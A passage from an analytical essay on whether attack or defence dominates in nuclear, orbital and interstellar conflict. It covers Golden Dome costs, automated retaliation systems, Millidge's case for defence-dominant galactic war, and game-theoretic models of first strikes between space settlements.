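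Finding every submarine would also be difficult. Kallenborn doubts that a state could easily manage a sensor network covering whole oceans and then strike everything it found. Searching for submarines reverses the usual roles in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, because the attacker has to cover every hiding place and the victim needs only one gap in that coverage. If the number of hiding places were fixed, very high spending by both sides could eventually make a disarming strike possible. But the victim can add hiding places by sending more submarines to sea or building decoys.

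According to the essay, the ability to retaliate is usually much easier to maintain than a full defence, but the attacker would probably still win because better AI would let it adapt faster. The essay also says that AI would stop speeding up research once physical experiments became the bottleneck. Its case is therefore strongest if one country has a long lead and hides what it is doing. If two countries are at a similar level, the defender's task looks easier.

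A government that merely believed such a strike was possible might still take dangerous precautions, such as preparing to launch its missiles as soon as it received a warning. Maas and colleagues think AI used in or around nuclear forces has a much greater potential to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms do.

### Weapons in orbit

Earth orbit is the closest thing to a real case of war in space, and satellites there seem easy to destroy. They follow predictable paths with nothing to hide behind, and armour is expensive to launch. A one-kilogram object that hits a satellite at 10 kilometres a second releases as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. The United States, Russia, China and India have each shot down one of their own satellites with a missile.

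An operator can protect a network against attacks on single satellites by launching thousands of small ones and accepting some losses. Destroying one achieves little, because another soon passes overhead, and the missile may have cost more than the satellite. But many satellites can also fail at once. In 1962 an American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites that were far from the explosion. Service can also be lost without damage to any satellite. Military Times reports that in early 2026, when SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using without permission, the disruption also left some Ukrainian units without communications.

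The United States plans to put weapons in orbit as part of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025. CBO, the US Congress's independent budget office, estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the president's order would cost 1.2 trillion dollars over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that about 720 billion dollars of this would pay for 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors, enough to engage ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time.

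The defender needs so many satellites because they must strike within three to five minutes of launch, and most of them are over some other part of Earth at any given moment. They also have to fly so low that air resistance brings them down after about five years, so the defender would have to buy the whole fleet four times in 20 years. That comes to 780 satellites and 72 billion dollars for each missile engaged. If the attacker could build another missile for 100 million dollars, the defender would spend 720 dollars for every dollar the attacker spent.

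Other estimates are higher still. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, cites a figure of 3.6 trillion dollars from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation. He also cites an American Physical Society panel, which thought stopping one modern solid-fuelled missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit.

The Pentagon expects to spend about 185 billion dollars on Golden Dome by 2035. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says outside estimates describe a larger system than he plans to build, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. He has also said he will not put the orbiting interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

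Even the $1.2 trillion version of Golden Dome would not stop a large attack by Russia or China. Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system* quotes CBO's warning that the system might defeat smaller raids by such a country but could also prompt that country to launch bigger ones.

Losing satellites also weakens a constellation of interceptors more than one that carries messages. Only about ten of the 7,800 interceptors, each assumed to stop one missile, are close enough to a launch site to help at any moment. An attacker who disabled those ten just before launching would face almost no orbital defence for the few minutes that mattered.

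Interceptors would have to become much cheaper to make a disarming nuclear strike possible. At CBO's price of 22 million dollars per satellite, 100,000 of them would cost 2.2 trillion dollars, and replacing them every five years would cost another 440 billion a year. If AI cut the price by 99 per cent, the first set would cost 22 billion, which a large military could easily afford. Nobody has shown that AI can cut the cost of such hardware by nearly that much.

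### Automated retaliation

According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, Golden Dome's first stage, due by 2028, has the narrower purpose of deterring a limited attack by a smaller power or a "decapitation" strike, which would try to kill a country's leaders before they could order a response. A government can also deter a decapitation strike by arranging for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders.

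The American strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine, a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to a device that could kill everyone on Earth. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device.

An attacker might hope that leaders whose country has already been destroyed would hold back, since they would gain nothing by killing millions of people elsewhere. The machine would remove that hope by making retaliation certain. Kahn nevertheless rejected the idea, because nobody could control the machine once it was running and a single mistake would kill everyone.

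The Soviet Union built a more cautious system, Perimeter, and put it into service in the mid-1980s. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would give a few officers in a deep bunker the authority to launch. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but decided against it.

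Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to start a war by mistake. Leaders who trusted it did not have to launch at the first warning, since retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and they were killed. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy that did not know it existed.

In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had caused the warning. A machine programmed to retaliate on such a warning would have started a nuclear war. One that responded only after detecting nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would not have been triggered, though a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might still have set it off.

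Whether automatic retaliation reduces the danger depends on how often it would fire by mistake. Suppose a country faces a 1 per cent chance of deliberate attack each year, and an automatic system cuts this to 0.3 per cent. If war would be equally bad with or without the system, it is worth having only if the chance of a fatal false alarm is below 0.7 per cent a year. If automatic retaliation would make any war twice as deadly, the limit falls to 0.2 per cent, or one fatal false alarm in 500 years. Nobody could demonstrate that reliability by testing, because no warning system has existed for anywhere near 500 years.

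Light lag would make mistakes harder to correct over interstellar distances. A laser beam cannot be called back, because no signal can overtake it. A projectile sent to the nearest star at nine-tenths of the speed of light would take about four years and eight months to arrive, and a recall signal would have to leave within about five and a half months of the launch to reach it in time. An enemy could try to forge such a signal, but if the builders made the projectile ignore recall signals, they could not stop it after discovering that the alarm was false.

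## Defence by distance, movement and dispersal

A beam that nobody can call back must still hit its target, and a society made of many small, moving pieces is hard to hit from a distance. Millidge built on this idea in November 2025 when he argued that war between mature galactic civilisations favours defence. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in which neither side has anything useful left to invent, and concludes that an attacker would use far more mass and energy to destroy the other side than the defender would use to survive. He expects such a war to last millions or even billions of years and to leave both sides poorer.

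### Habitats that move

By the time a laser beam from Andromeda reached its target, the information used to aim it would be five million years old. In Millidge's scenario, defenders exploit this delay by abandoning planets and stars. They extract the hydrogen from their stars and divide it among billions of fusion-powered habitats, which change course at random every few thousand years.

Moving that often would take little mass or energy. Suppose a habitat houses a million people who each use 10 kilowatts. Fuel for a billion years would weigh about 500 million tonnes and, as liquid hydrogen, would form a ball 2.4 kilometres across. The habitat could change its speed by 30 metres a second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, by throwing out a thousandth of its mass at 30 kilometres a second. That would take as much energy as its people use in about nine months. After five million years,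 the habitat could be anywhere within half a light year of where the attacker expected it. Even Millidge's beam of 10³⁵ watts, spread over that whole area, would be no brighter than sunlight on Earth.

Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* argues that large satellite networks, which rely on dispersal, are shifting the balance in orbit decisively towards defence. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, had already called offence dominance in orbit a misperception that pushes states into self-defeating policies. A satellite network can keep carrying messages after losing a hundred satellites. Dispersing people across many habitats similarly protects a civilisation as a whole, but each person remains exposed to an attack on their own habitat and would die if it were destroyed.

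Millidge admits that this safety has drawbacks. Collecting energy around a star is more efficient than carrying fuel, and a very large mind works fastest when its parts are close together. Ten billion habitats spread evenly through the disc of the Milky Way would be about nine light years apart, so a habitat would wait about 18 years for its nearest neighbour to answer a question. A society could not stay compact in peacetime and scatter when war came, because a laser gives no warning, so it would have to accept slower thought and conversation permanently.

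Slow communication also weakens his assumption that each galaxy is more or less one unified civilisation. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) cites work by the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan suggesting that no single authority could coordinate a whole galaxy. Its defence would then fall to loosely linked regional commands. A society that scatters to escape enemies in Andromeda may therefore divide into many independent powers, which is one of the conditions Stone's argument needs.

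### Pushing a projectile off course

Random movement is a weaker defence against a relativistic projectile, because the projectile can detect its target again as it approaches. Millidge replies that the defender only has to push the projectile slightly off course rather than destroy it, because space is so empty that it will then almost certainly hit nothing.

The push needed depends on the size of the target. A defender on Earth who first sees a projectile travelling at 0.9c when it is one light hour away has about 400 seconds before impact. To miss Earth, the projectile has to move sideways by at least one Earth radius in that time, which takes a sideways speed of about 16 kilometres a second. A habitat a few kilometres wide is safe if the projectile misses by 100 kilometres, which takes only 250 metres a second.

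Both figures are for a push that begins as soon as the defender sees the projectile. But a laser beam fired from Earth at that moment would take just over three minutes to reach it. Only about 210 seconds would then remain, so the required speeds almost double. The table shows how much the defender gains from detecting the projectile farther out, and from stationing lasers there too.

| Projectile detected at | Position of the laser | Time left when the push begins | Sideways speed to miss Earth | Sideways speed to miss a habitat by 100 km |
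|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light hour | at the target | 210 seconds | 30 km/s | 475 m/s |
| 1 light hour | beside the sensor | 67 minutes | 1.6 km/s | 25 m/s |
| 1 light year | at the target | 21 days | 3.5 m/s | 5 cm/s |
| 1 light year | beside the sensor | 13 months | 18 cm/s | 3 mm/s |

The anonymous critic in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* gives 25 metres a second for a projectile detected from the target when it is one light hour away. This figure is correct only if a laser is already beside the projectile's path.

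The critic also objects that deflecting a projectile of a million tonnes would take about 10²⁰ joules, which is too much to call a nudge. But at 0.9c such a projectile carries 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, so deflecting it takes only about a millionth of its energy, which supports Millidge. The defender's main difficulty is power, because delivering 10²⁰ joules in 200 seconds takes 5 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 26,000 times humanity's present use, whereas the attacker could take months or years over the launch.

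A laser needs much less energy if it boils material off one side of the projectile, because the escaping vapour pushes the rest the other way. If the vapour leaves at 10 kilometres a second and the laser starts 210 seconds before impact, it would have to boil away about a tenth of the projectile to save a habitat, and all but a thousandth to save Earth. Even that would not help Earth much, because the vapour would spread only about 900 kilometres in that time, so nearly all of it would still hit the planet, with nearly all of the original energy.

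A planet is therefore much harder to defend than a habitat. It is too wide for a late push to make a projectile miss, it cannot move out of the way, and the wreckage of a destroyed projectile is almost as dangerous as the projectile itself. Defenders need to act days or months ahead, and judging by the table, they probably need lasers far from the planet. To push a projectile first detected one light year away, a laser at the target would have to be almost 90,000 kilometres wide to focus on a spot 7 metres in radius. An outpost near the projectile's path could use a far smaller laser.

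If an early push of 18 centimetres a second is enough to save Earth, the projectile can undo it with a short burn of its engines. The defender therefore has to blind the projectile or wreck its engines first. Millidge expects lasers to do this, since the projectile's sensors have to be on its surface, and he points out that the projectile will run out of fuel long before a star-powered laser runs out of energy.

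The projectile can also dodge. If it accelerates sideways at a tenth of Earth's gravity, it could be more than 1,000 kilometres off the course the defender last observed by the time a beam from the target arrives. A beam a few metres wide would almost certainly miss. Beams from outposts close to the projectile's path would arrive sooner, giving it less time to dodge.

Millidge also suggests scattering dust along the likely routes, so that the energy the attacker put into the projectile would destroy it. At 0.9c, a collision with a one-gram pebble would release as much energy as 28 kilotons of TNT, enough to vaporise the 2,600-tonne iron projectile several times over if the heat spread evenly through it. Covering Earth's whole disc with one pebble per 49 square metres, the area of the projectile's face, would take about 2.6 million tonnes of rock, the mass of an asteroid less than 120 metres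 across. The screen would have to be in the right direction and far enough out for the debris to spread before it reached Earth. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* describes placing a barrier in a projectile's path as extraordinarily difficult.

### Seeing the attack coming

All of these defences depend on finding the projectile in time. Millidge proposes telescopes and radar outposts around the whole galaxy, extending hundreds of thousands of light years or more beyond it. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* says that the defence must cover a total volume of 1.4 × 10¹⁶ cubic light years, including the thin halo of stars around the disc.

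The task is smaller than that, because an attacker from outside has to cross the edge. A sphere 300,000 light years wide has a surface of about 280 billion square light years. One sensor per square light year would be roughly one for every star in the galaxy, and a civilisation with self-replicating factories could plausibly build that many.

It is less certain that those sensors would notice anything. A projectile could pass more than half a light year from the nearest one, and the thinner gas outside the disc would heat it much less than the gas between the stars does. Radar would be no better at that range, since an echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. This seems the weakest part of Millidge's case. He thinks detection will tend to favour the defender but says this is not guaranteed.

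### Invaders have to brake

Projectiles can destroy a galaxy's settlements, but to capture the galaxy an attacker must send ships that stop there. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge gives two reasons why this favours the defender.

An invading ship has to carry fuel for braking, and its launcher has to accelerate that fuel too. Wiblin describes this as carrying about the same amount again, which is far too low. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, stopping from half the speed of light with a fission rocket, needs a launch mass more than a million times its own. A ship with a magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against thin gas, would need much less of this fuel.

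Both methods of braking reveal the ship to the defenders. A rocket brakes by firing its exhaust towards them, and a magnetic sail glows as it slows down. Millidge expects a large fleet to brake for thousands of years in full view and then face an enemy whose factories are all nearby.

This argument is convincing for a fleet but much less so for a seed. A 500-tonne machine, not counting its braking equipment, must lose about 7 × 10²¹ joules to stop from half the speed of light. Over a thousand years, that averages 220 gigawatts. For a 30-gram machine, the average would be 13 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric heaters use. Braking equipment would raise both figures, but a small probe could still be thousands or millions of times dimmer than a fleet.

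*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* goes too far in claiming that a defence against self-replicating probes must stop every one because a single survivor could start the attack again. A newly landed probe needs time to build an industry, and the defenders may find it first. Millidge's defence includes a permanent search for such probes inside the galaxy. He treats them as the attacker's best long-term hope, because a weapon built inside the defender's galaxy would aim with information hundreds or thousands of years old instead of millions.

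### Hiding places and assumptions

Millidge also suggests hiding important equipment on the far side of a black hole from a known enemy. The black hole would swallow part of an incoming beam and bend the rest. The critic replies that the bent light comes to a focus behind the hole, so that could be the most dangerous place to put the equipment.

The critic is largely right. By a rough calculation, the shadow behind the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is less than 50 million kilometres long, a third of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Beyond that, light bent around the hole reaches every point and is brightest along the line directly behind it. Equipment also could not stay in the shadow, because an object orbiting that close would circle the hole in about 40 minutes and spend most of each orbit outside the shadow.

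The critic is also right about heat. A habitat has to radiate away all the energy it uses, however far it is from its neighbours. The habitat for a million people would need about 22 square kilometres of radiators at room temperature. Cooling the radiators to 30 degrees above absolute zero would make each square metre emit a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the habitat would need about 220,000 square kilometres of them, slightly more than the area of Great Britain.

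A habitat's heat reveals where it is now. This helps guide a projectile with sensors on board, but not a laser in another galaxy, which has to be aimed at where the habitat will be millions of years later. Movement is the main protection in Millidge's plan, and he describes a well-defended galaxy as an even glow of waste heat without bright centres to aim at. He also recommends keeping spare factories switched off and cold, which would make them hard to find.

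The critic's more basic complaint is that Millidge's result is circular because it assumes two equal, fully prepared sides. It would be fairer to call the result conditional, since Millidge himself says that a first strike using few resources could destroy a young or careless civilisation. Equality also matters less for some defences than for others. If deflecting a projectile takes a millionth of the energy it carries, a defender with far fewer resources than the attacker can still deflect it, but only if the defender can see it.

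His argument also excludes wormholes and faster-than-light travel, either of which could remove the delays that protect his habitats. This is reasonable, because nobody can estimate the costs of technologies whose physics is unknown. Leaving out vacuum decay is harder to justify, since it does not conflict with known physics and would destroy a moving habitat as surely as a planet. His conclusion therefore applies only to weapons that have to find their targets.

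### Shorter distances

Millidge concedes that the defender's advantage shrinks as the enemy gets closer. He thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or between factions within one galaxy, with only a small advantage left for the defender. The next table shows why. Its third column gives the distance a habitat moves from its expected position if it changes speed by 1 metre a second just after the light an attacker uses to aim has left it.

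| Attacker's distance | Age of the aim when a beam arrives | Distance moved after a change of 1 m/s | Longest warning of a projectile at 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light hour | 2 hours | 7 km | 400 seconds |
| 4.2 light years, the nearest star | 8.4 years | 265,000 km | about 6 months |
| 50,000 light years | 100,000 years | 3 billion km | 5,600 years |
| 2.5 million light years, Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 280,000 years |

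A large habitat can barely move out of the way of a beam fired from within its own planetary system. If the beam comes from a neighbouring star, the habitat has time to move much farther, but perhaps not far enough. An attacker using the Sun's entire output could light up a disc 265,000 kilometres in radius with over a million times the intensity of sunlight, and would not need to know where in the disc the habitat was. For the habitat's possible positions to cover so large an area that a beam spread across it would be no brighter than sunlight, the habitat would have to change speed by about 1.1 kilometres a second within 8.4 years. For the habitat described earlier, loaded with fuel for a billion years, this change of speed would take 26 years of its power.

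A habitat carrying much less fuel could do it, and the attacker would have to use a star's output on each target in turn. Even so, the edge Millidge gives the defender looks doubtful here. Dodging a beam from a type II civilisation at the next star takes almost forty times the change in speed needed to dodge one from the whole of Andromeda, even though the nearer beam is some 260 million times weaker.

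Planets are the most vulnerable targets. *Colder War* lists four things that made a first strike so tempting in the early Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nobody could defend against them, and nobody could detect them in time to respond. A beam aimed at a planet from a neighbouring star has all four features. An attack on habitats that follow random courses lacks some of them, but a young civilisation has no such habitats.

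Millidge says humanity is in this position, and would still be in it after settling several planets and starting to surround the Sun with collectors. He wants a sensible share of civilisation to move away from large, predictable bodies as an early precaution. Wiblin thinks we could have backups on random orbits around the Solar System within a thousand years, and that an attack in that time is very unlikely.

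Such backups would help against projectiles and weak lasers, but not against the attacker Millidge describes. A beam of 10³⁵ watts could cover everything within 1,000 astronomical units of the Sun at about a thousand times the intensity of sunlight. The backups would have to be about half a light year away to survive it, so for a long time this defence would protect only people who had almost left the Solar System.

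### Whether the first settlers keep a galaxy

Millidge infers from the defender's advantage that whoever settles a galaxy first will keep it. If conquering a galaxy takes more resources than it yields, nobody who wants resources will attempt it. His example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips, which, once settlement had ended, would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading the next. He expects short wars where two groups of settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time, and afterwards a universe divided cleanly between the winners.

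Early choices could then have permanent effects. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) lists strong defence dominance as one development that could make an early outcome last, because a perpetual balance of power would prevent outsiders from interfering. Wiblin concludes that the relatively brief period of settlement, perhaps a few million years, will decide who controls most of the universe's resources. He adds that whether it is good for our descendants to take this galaxy depends on whether they would use it better than whoever might otherwise come later.

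The inference is stronger for galaxies than for anything smaller. Within a single solar system, an early lead may matter because it makes an attack possible. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that whoever first starts building a swarm of solar collectors could have about five times a rival's energy near the end of construction, and could use it to destroy that rival. It leaves open whether anyone could reach resources first and then defend them. The first settler might still end up with everything, but by attacking rivals successfully, and others would have good reason to stop it early.

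A galaxy is also easier to defend against an attacker who wants to own it than against one who wants to ruin it. Millidge argues that a would-be owner would be deterred because an attack would use more resources than it gained, but he accepts that hatred or ideology could drive a destructive attacker to continue a bombardment anyway. Moving habitats might survive that bombardment, but they would have to keep moving for as long as it lasted, which would slow their thought and communication.

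Anyone who accepts both Millidge's conclusion and Stone's worry also has to decide how soon to settle. If first settlers keep what they take, a civilisation that delays may find the galaxies it could have reached already occupied, so Millidge says that early civilisations should settle quickly. Stone wants a system of government in place first. A civilisation that paused for only a few thousand years would lose very little territory unless a rival was already close behind, because reaching another galaxy takes millions of years.

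## Why settlements might strike first

If conquering a galaxy would take more resources than it yields, as Millidge argues, then greed is not a motive for attack. But a settlement that wants nothing from its neighbour may still attack out of fear that the neighbour will attack first. This fear would be hardest to calm among planets around neighbouring stars, where defence is weakest.

### The security dilemma

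Governments that would all prefer peace can still frighten one another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain depended on imports, so it needed a fleet that could keep the sea lanes open. Any fleet strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis thinks the British were right about that, but they overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade were to the British navy. Promises could not settle the matter, because no government can bind its successors.

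The dilemma is worse when attack is cheaper than defence, or when nobody can tell defensive equipment from offensive. Much of a spacefaring society's equipment, such as asteroid tugs and launch lasers, could be used for either purpose, and a fast enough spacecraft is itself a weapon. The engineer Kenneth Roy writes that a space shuttle moving at a tenth of the speed of light would be a planet killer. This is an exaggeration, since 100 tonnes at that speed carries about 11,000 megatons, less than a five-thousandth of the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. But a ship of 660,000 tonnes at the same speed would match that impact, and a ship full of settlers might well be that heavy.

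The costs of attack and defence also affect how an arms race ends. Suppose a settlement builds launchers for 100 billion dollars, and its neighbour can cancel the threat for 50 billion. The neighbour's new equipment is slightly threatening too, so the settlement spends another 25 billion. If each addition continues to be half the one before, the two sides together never spend more than 200 billion. If cancelling a threat instead takes twice as much money as creating it, the additions go from 100 billion to 200, 400 and 800 billion, and keep doubling until one side runs out of money or attacks.

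Governments' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can matter as much as the actual balance. In 1914, the mistaken belief that moving first would bring an advantage put Europe's armies under pressure to hurry. The same countries' navies knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it hopeless to attack a fleet in port, so they prepared to defend themselves.

Countries have usually been able to wait and see because they are hard to destroy. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's answer to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A state that an enemy can easily destroy has more reason to be suspicious, and to attack at the slightest provocation. A civilisation confined to one planet would be in that position if a neighbour could ruin the planet with a single shot.

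### When a first strike pays

A simple model shows how frightened a settlement would have to be before it struck. Count everything it could lose as 1, and let p be the chance, in its own estimation, that its neighbour will attack and destroy it. A first strike would remove that threat, but it costs a share c of what is at stake and brings a chance r of fatal retaliation. The expected loss from waiting is p, and the expected loss from striking is about c + r, so striking pays when:

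p > c + r

Suppose the settlement loses a hundredth of what is at stake by launching the strike, so c is 0.01. If the neighbour has a 5 per cent chance of hitting back (r = 0.05), the settlement should strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 6 per cent. If the neighbour's chance of hitting back is 50 per cent (r = 0.5), the threshold is 51 per cent.

These figures count only the striker's own losses. A settlement that cared about the people it would kill would also have to include their deaths in c. If it considered killing them as bad as losing 30 per cent of everything it had, c would be 0.31, and the threshold would be 36 per cent even if the neighbour could hardly hit back.

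The value of p also depends on the period the settlement considers. A 0.1 per cent chance of attack each year adds up to 6 per cent in about 62 years and to 51 per cent in about 710 years. A settlement that plans for centuries could therefore conclude that it should strike a neighbour that is very unlikely to attack in any given year. It would have a good reason to wait only if it expected to learn more about the neighbour or relations to improve.

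Settlements might also attack because they fear that others will attack out of fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could be driven towards attack in this way. Suppose 3 per cent of settlements will attack anyone, and the rest would strike only if they thought the chance of a given neighbour attacking was above 6 per cent. Nobody would then strike out of fear. But if one in twenty of the peaceful settlements would strike at a 3 per cent risk, the chance that a given neighbour will attack rises to almost 8 per cent (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05), which is enough to make the others strike too. If the others had a threshold of 51 per cent, they would not strike.

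A high threshold does not remove the danger completely. If each of two settlements is convinced that the other is about to attack, p is close to 1, and striking is the better choice for each even when r is 0.5. Both would be better off if they held back, but each can safely do so only if it trusts the other to do the same.

### Retaliation between stars

In the model, second-strike capability can also keep the peace without protecting anyone, because it raises r for a would-be attacker. It also makes each side less afraid of the other, since each knows that the other has more to lose by attacking. Retaliation does not have to be certain. Seven hidden bases, each with only a one in ten chance of surviving and hitting back, together give an r of about 0.52 if their chances are independent.

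Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked. The philosopher Torres argues in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that deterrence would fail in a settled galaxy because there could be billions of species, and nobody could reliably tell which one had fired. How serious this problem is depends on the weapon and the number of neighbours. A laser beam points back to its source, so survivors outside the beam might be able to trace it, but a projectile can change course on the way. A self-replicating probe can build its weapon at an empty star, leaving the victim with almost no evidence of who sent the probe. A victim that guessed wrong would attack an innocent settlement, so an attack on anyone would give everyone nearby reason to fear retaliation.

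An attacker that has spread to many worlds also risks a smaller share of what it has. Jervis notes that a state that becomes invulnerable through greater power can use its safety as a base for exploiting others. If retaliation would destroy only one of the attacker's ten worlds, a 50 per cent chance of retaliation means an expected loss of only 5 per cent of what it has. The table, in which c is always 0.01, shows how hidden origins and unequal spread can prevent a retaliatory force from deterring an attack.

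| The victim's position | Attacker's expected loss from retaliation | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no means of hitting back | 5% | 6% |
| An even chance of hitting back fatally | 50% | 51% |
| The same, but only a one in ten chance of identifying the attacker | 5% | 6% |
| The same, but able to destroy only one of the attacker's ten worlds | 5% | 6% |

Spreading out is less dangerous if both sides do it. If each has ten worlds and any attack ruins only one, the victim loses a tenth of what it has. The expected loss from waiting is then p/10, while that from striking is still 6 per cent, so the threshold is 60 per cent.

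Light lag weakens deterrence in some ways and strengthens it in others. Two settlements 4.2 light years apart need 8.4 years to exchange a question and an answer, so they cannot clear up a misunderstanding in a crisis, and any inspector's report is more than four years old when it arrives. If the settlements are 20 light years apart and fight with lasers, retaliation arrives 40 years after the first shot, when the officials who ordered it may be dead. An automatic system could maintain the threat of retaliation for that long, but it could also start a war by mistake.

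However, an attacker's information about its target would be almost nine years old by the time a projectile travelling at nine-tenths of the speed of light arrived from 4.2 light years away. The victim may have built hidden bases or launched weapons of its own since then. A victim that saw the slow launch would also have about 13 months to fire back, so this weapon is a poor choice for a disarming strike. A beam that could ruin the planet directly would be more dangerous, because it would give no warning.

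### Neighbours who grow apart

Torres expects that as settlers spread, they will think an attack more likely. People on different worlds will adapt to different surroundings, alter their bodies and minds with technology, and develop their own languages, religions and political systems. Eventually they will become many species that cannot understand one another's intentions, or perhaps communicate at all. Some may wonder whether the others are conscious, and feel no duty to spare beings they think cannot suffer. In the model, distrust raises p and indifference lowers c, so both make a first strike more attractive.

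On Earth, people who distrust each other can rely on a government to punish attackers. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called such a power a Leviathan, and Torres argues that none could work between the stars because help would arrive too late. The star Gliese 581, for example, is 20.4 light years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to come back. Torres adds that defences have often lagged behind new weapons. Even if they eventually catch up, a brief weakness could be fatal when the weapons can end a civilisation.

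John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the argument from two premises, that keeping the peace in space requires some kind of Leviathan and that nobody can build one. It follows that people who settle space cannot avoid the possibility of a catastrophic war. This conclusion is modest, because a possible war may still be very unlikely. Torres nevertheless draws a strong recommendation from it in a journal article, arguing that settlement should be delayed and that "the longer the delay, the better". Some scholars think that democracies, or countries that trade with each other, seldom fight even without a common government. Torres replies that settlements may be neither democratic nor linked by trade.

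Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, denies that divergence leads to hostility. Aggression, defence of territory and favouritism towards relatives are products of natural selection, and he expects beings who design their own descendants to leave these traits behind. He may be right, but under the model a settlement only has to want to survive and distrust its neighbour to strike first. Ćirković also weakens his own case by arguing that, among machines with strange goals, one bent on building spaceships would defeat one bent on making paperclips and so leave more descendants. That is also selection, and it would favour civilisations that expand and win their conflicts.

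His more serious objection is that the same argument would apply on Earth. People here will also alter their bodies and minds and develop new ways of life, and they live much closer to their rivals than settlers around different stars would. If diversity inevitably leads to war, governments should suppress it on Earth too. Ćirković finds that conclusion repugnant and notes that many of history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity.

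This argument is not decisive, because Torres blames war not only on diversity but also on distance, which prevents policing, and on the difficulty of identifying attackers. Both problems are much less severe on Earth, so someone could accept Torres's argument about space settlements and still welcome diversity on Earth. Ćirković argues more convincingly that settling space adds less danger than Torres suggests, because much of the divergence will happen anyway.

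### Whether distance removes the motive

Hobbes gave three reasons why people fight: competition for scarce things, fear for their safety, and the wish for a fearsome reputation. Danaher thinks isolation weakens these reasons. Settlements that share no resources and rarely communicate would have little to quarrel over, and he asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He suspects that staying on a crowded Earth is less safe than settling space.

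Ćirković agrees that plunder would be pointless when so much is unclaimed, and adds that losing defenders could destroy whatever the invaders had come for, except the star. Zealots could spread their ideology by radio with fewer resources than by invading. He also claims that defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, logistics and concentrating their forces. That advantage would help them much more against an invading fleet than against a beam.

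He is also right on a narrow point when he criticises Torres's idea of weapons that destroy galaxies. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, which is more than the energy released by converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns. But an attacker would not need to separate the stars to kill the galaxy's inhabitants.

Distance therefore removes most of the reasons for competition but only some of the reasons for fear. If fewer settlements could gain from war, fewer would be hostile, and their neighbours would have less reason to attack out of fear. If 1 per cent of settlements were hostile, p would be far below even the 6 per cent threshold, unless many settlements were nervous.

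Danaher also objects to Torres's reasoning itself, which asks people to act on a chain of unlikely events because the outcome would be so terrible. He points out that people who reason this way are also the most likely to attack a neighbour over a speculative threat. The model supports this objection. If a settlement could strike with little effort and no fear of retaliation, so that c + r was only 0.001, a one in 500 chance of being attacked would be enough to justify killing everyone on another world. A settlement that ignored such small chances, or put a high value on its neighbours' lives, would be safer to live beside.

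### War within the Solar System

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues that expansion becomes dangerous long before anyone reaches another star. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) lists six ways Deudney thinks this could happen. Settlers would have new opportunities for war and could turn asteroids into weapons. Restraints on dangerous technologies would loosen, governments could become totalitarian, and new species might turn hostile. Expansion would also create unforeseen dangers. Deudney accepts satellites and other space activities that protect Earth, but he wants to prohibit large-scale settlement.

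According to Roy's review of the book, Deudney argues that each settlement would depend on fragile life support, so its rulers would have to watch everybody closely for signs of instability. He expects many settlements to become small dictatorships, which might fight one another as the Greek city states did, but with far deadlier weapons. Terraforming tools could also sterilise a planet that already has life.

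The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, by contrast, thinks such fragility might discourage war. Which of them is right depends largely on whether a settlement could retaliate after a surprise attack. If all of them could, they would have strong reasons to leave each other alone, but if an attack would leave the victim helpless, each would have a reason to strike first.

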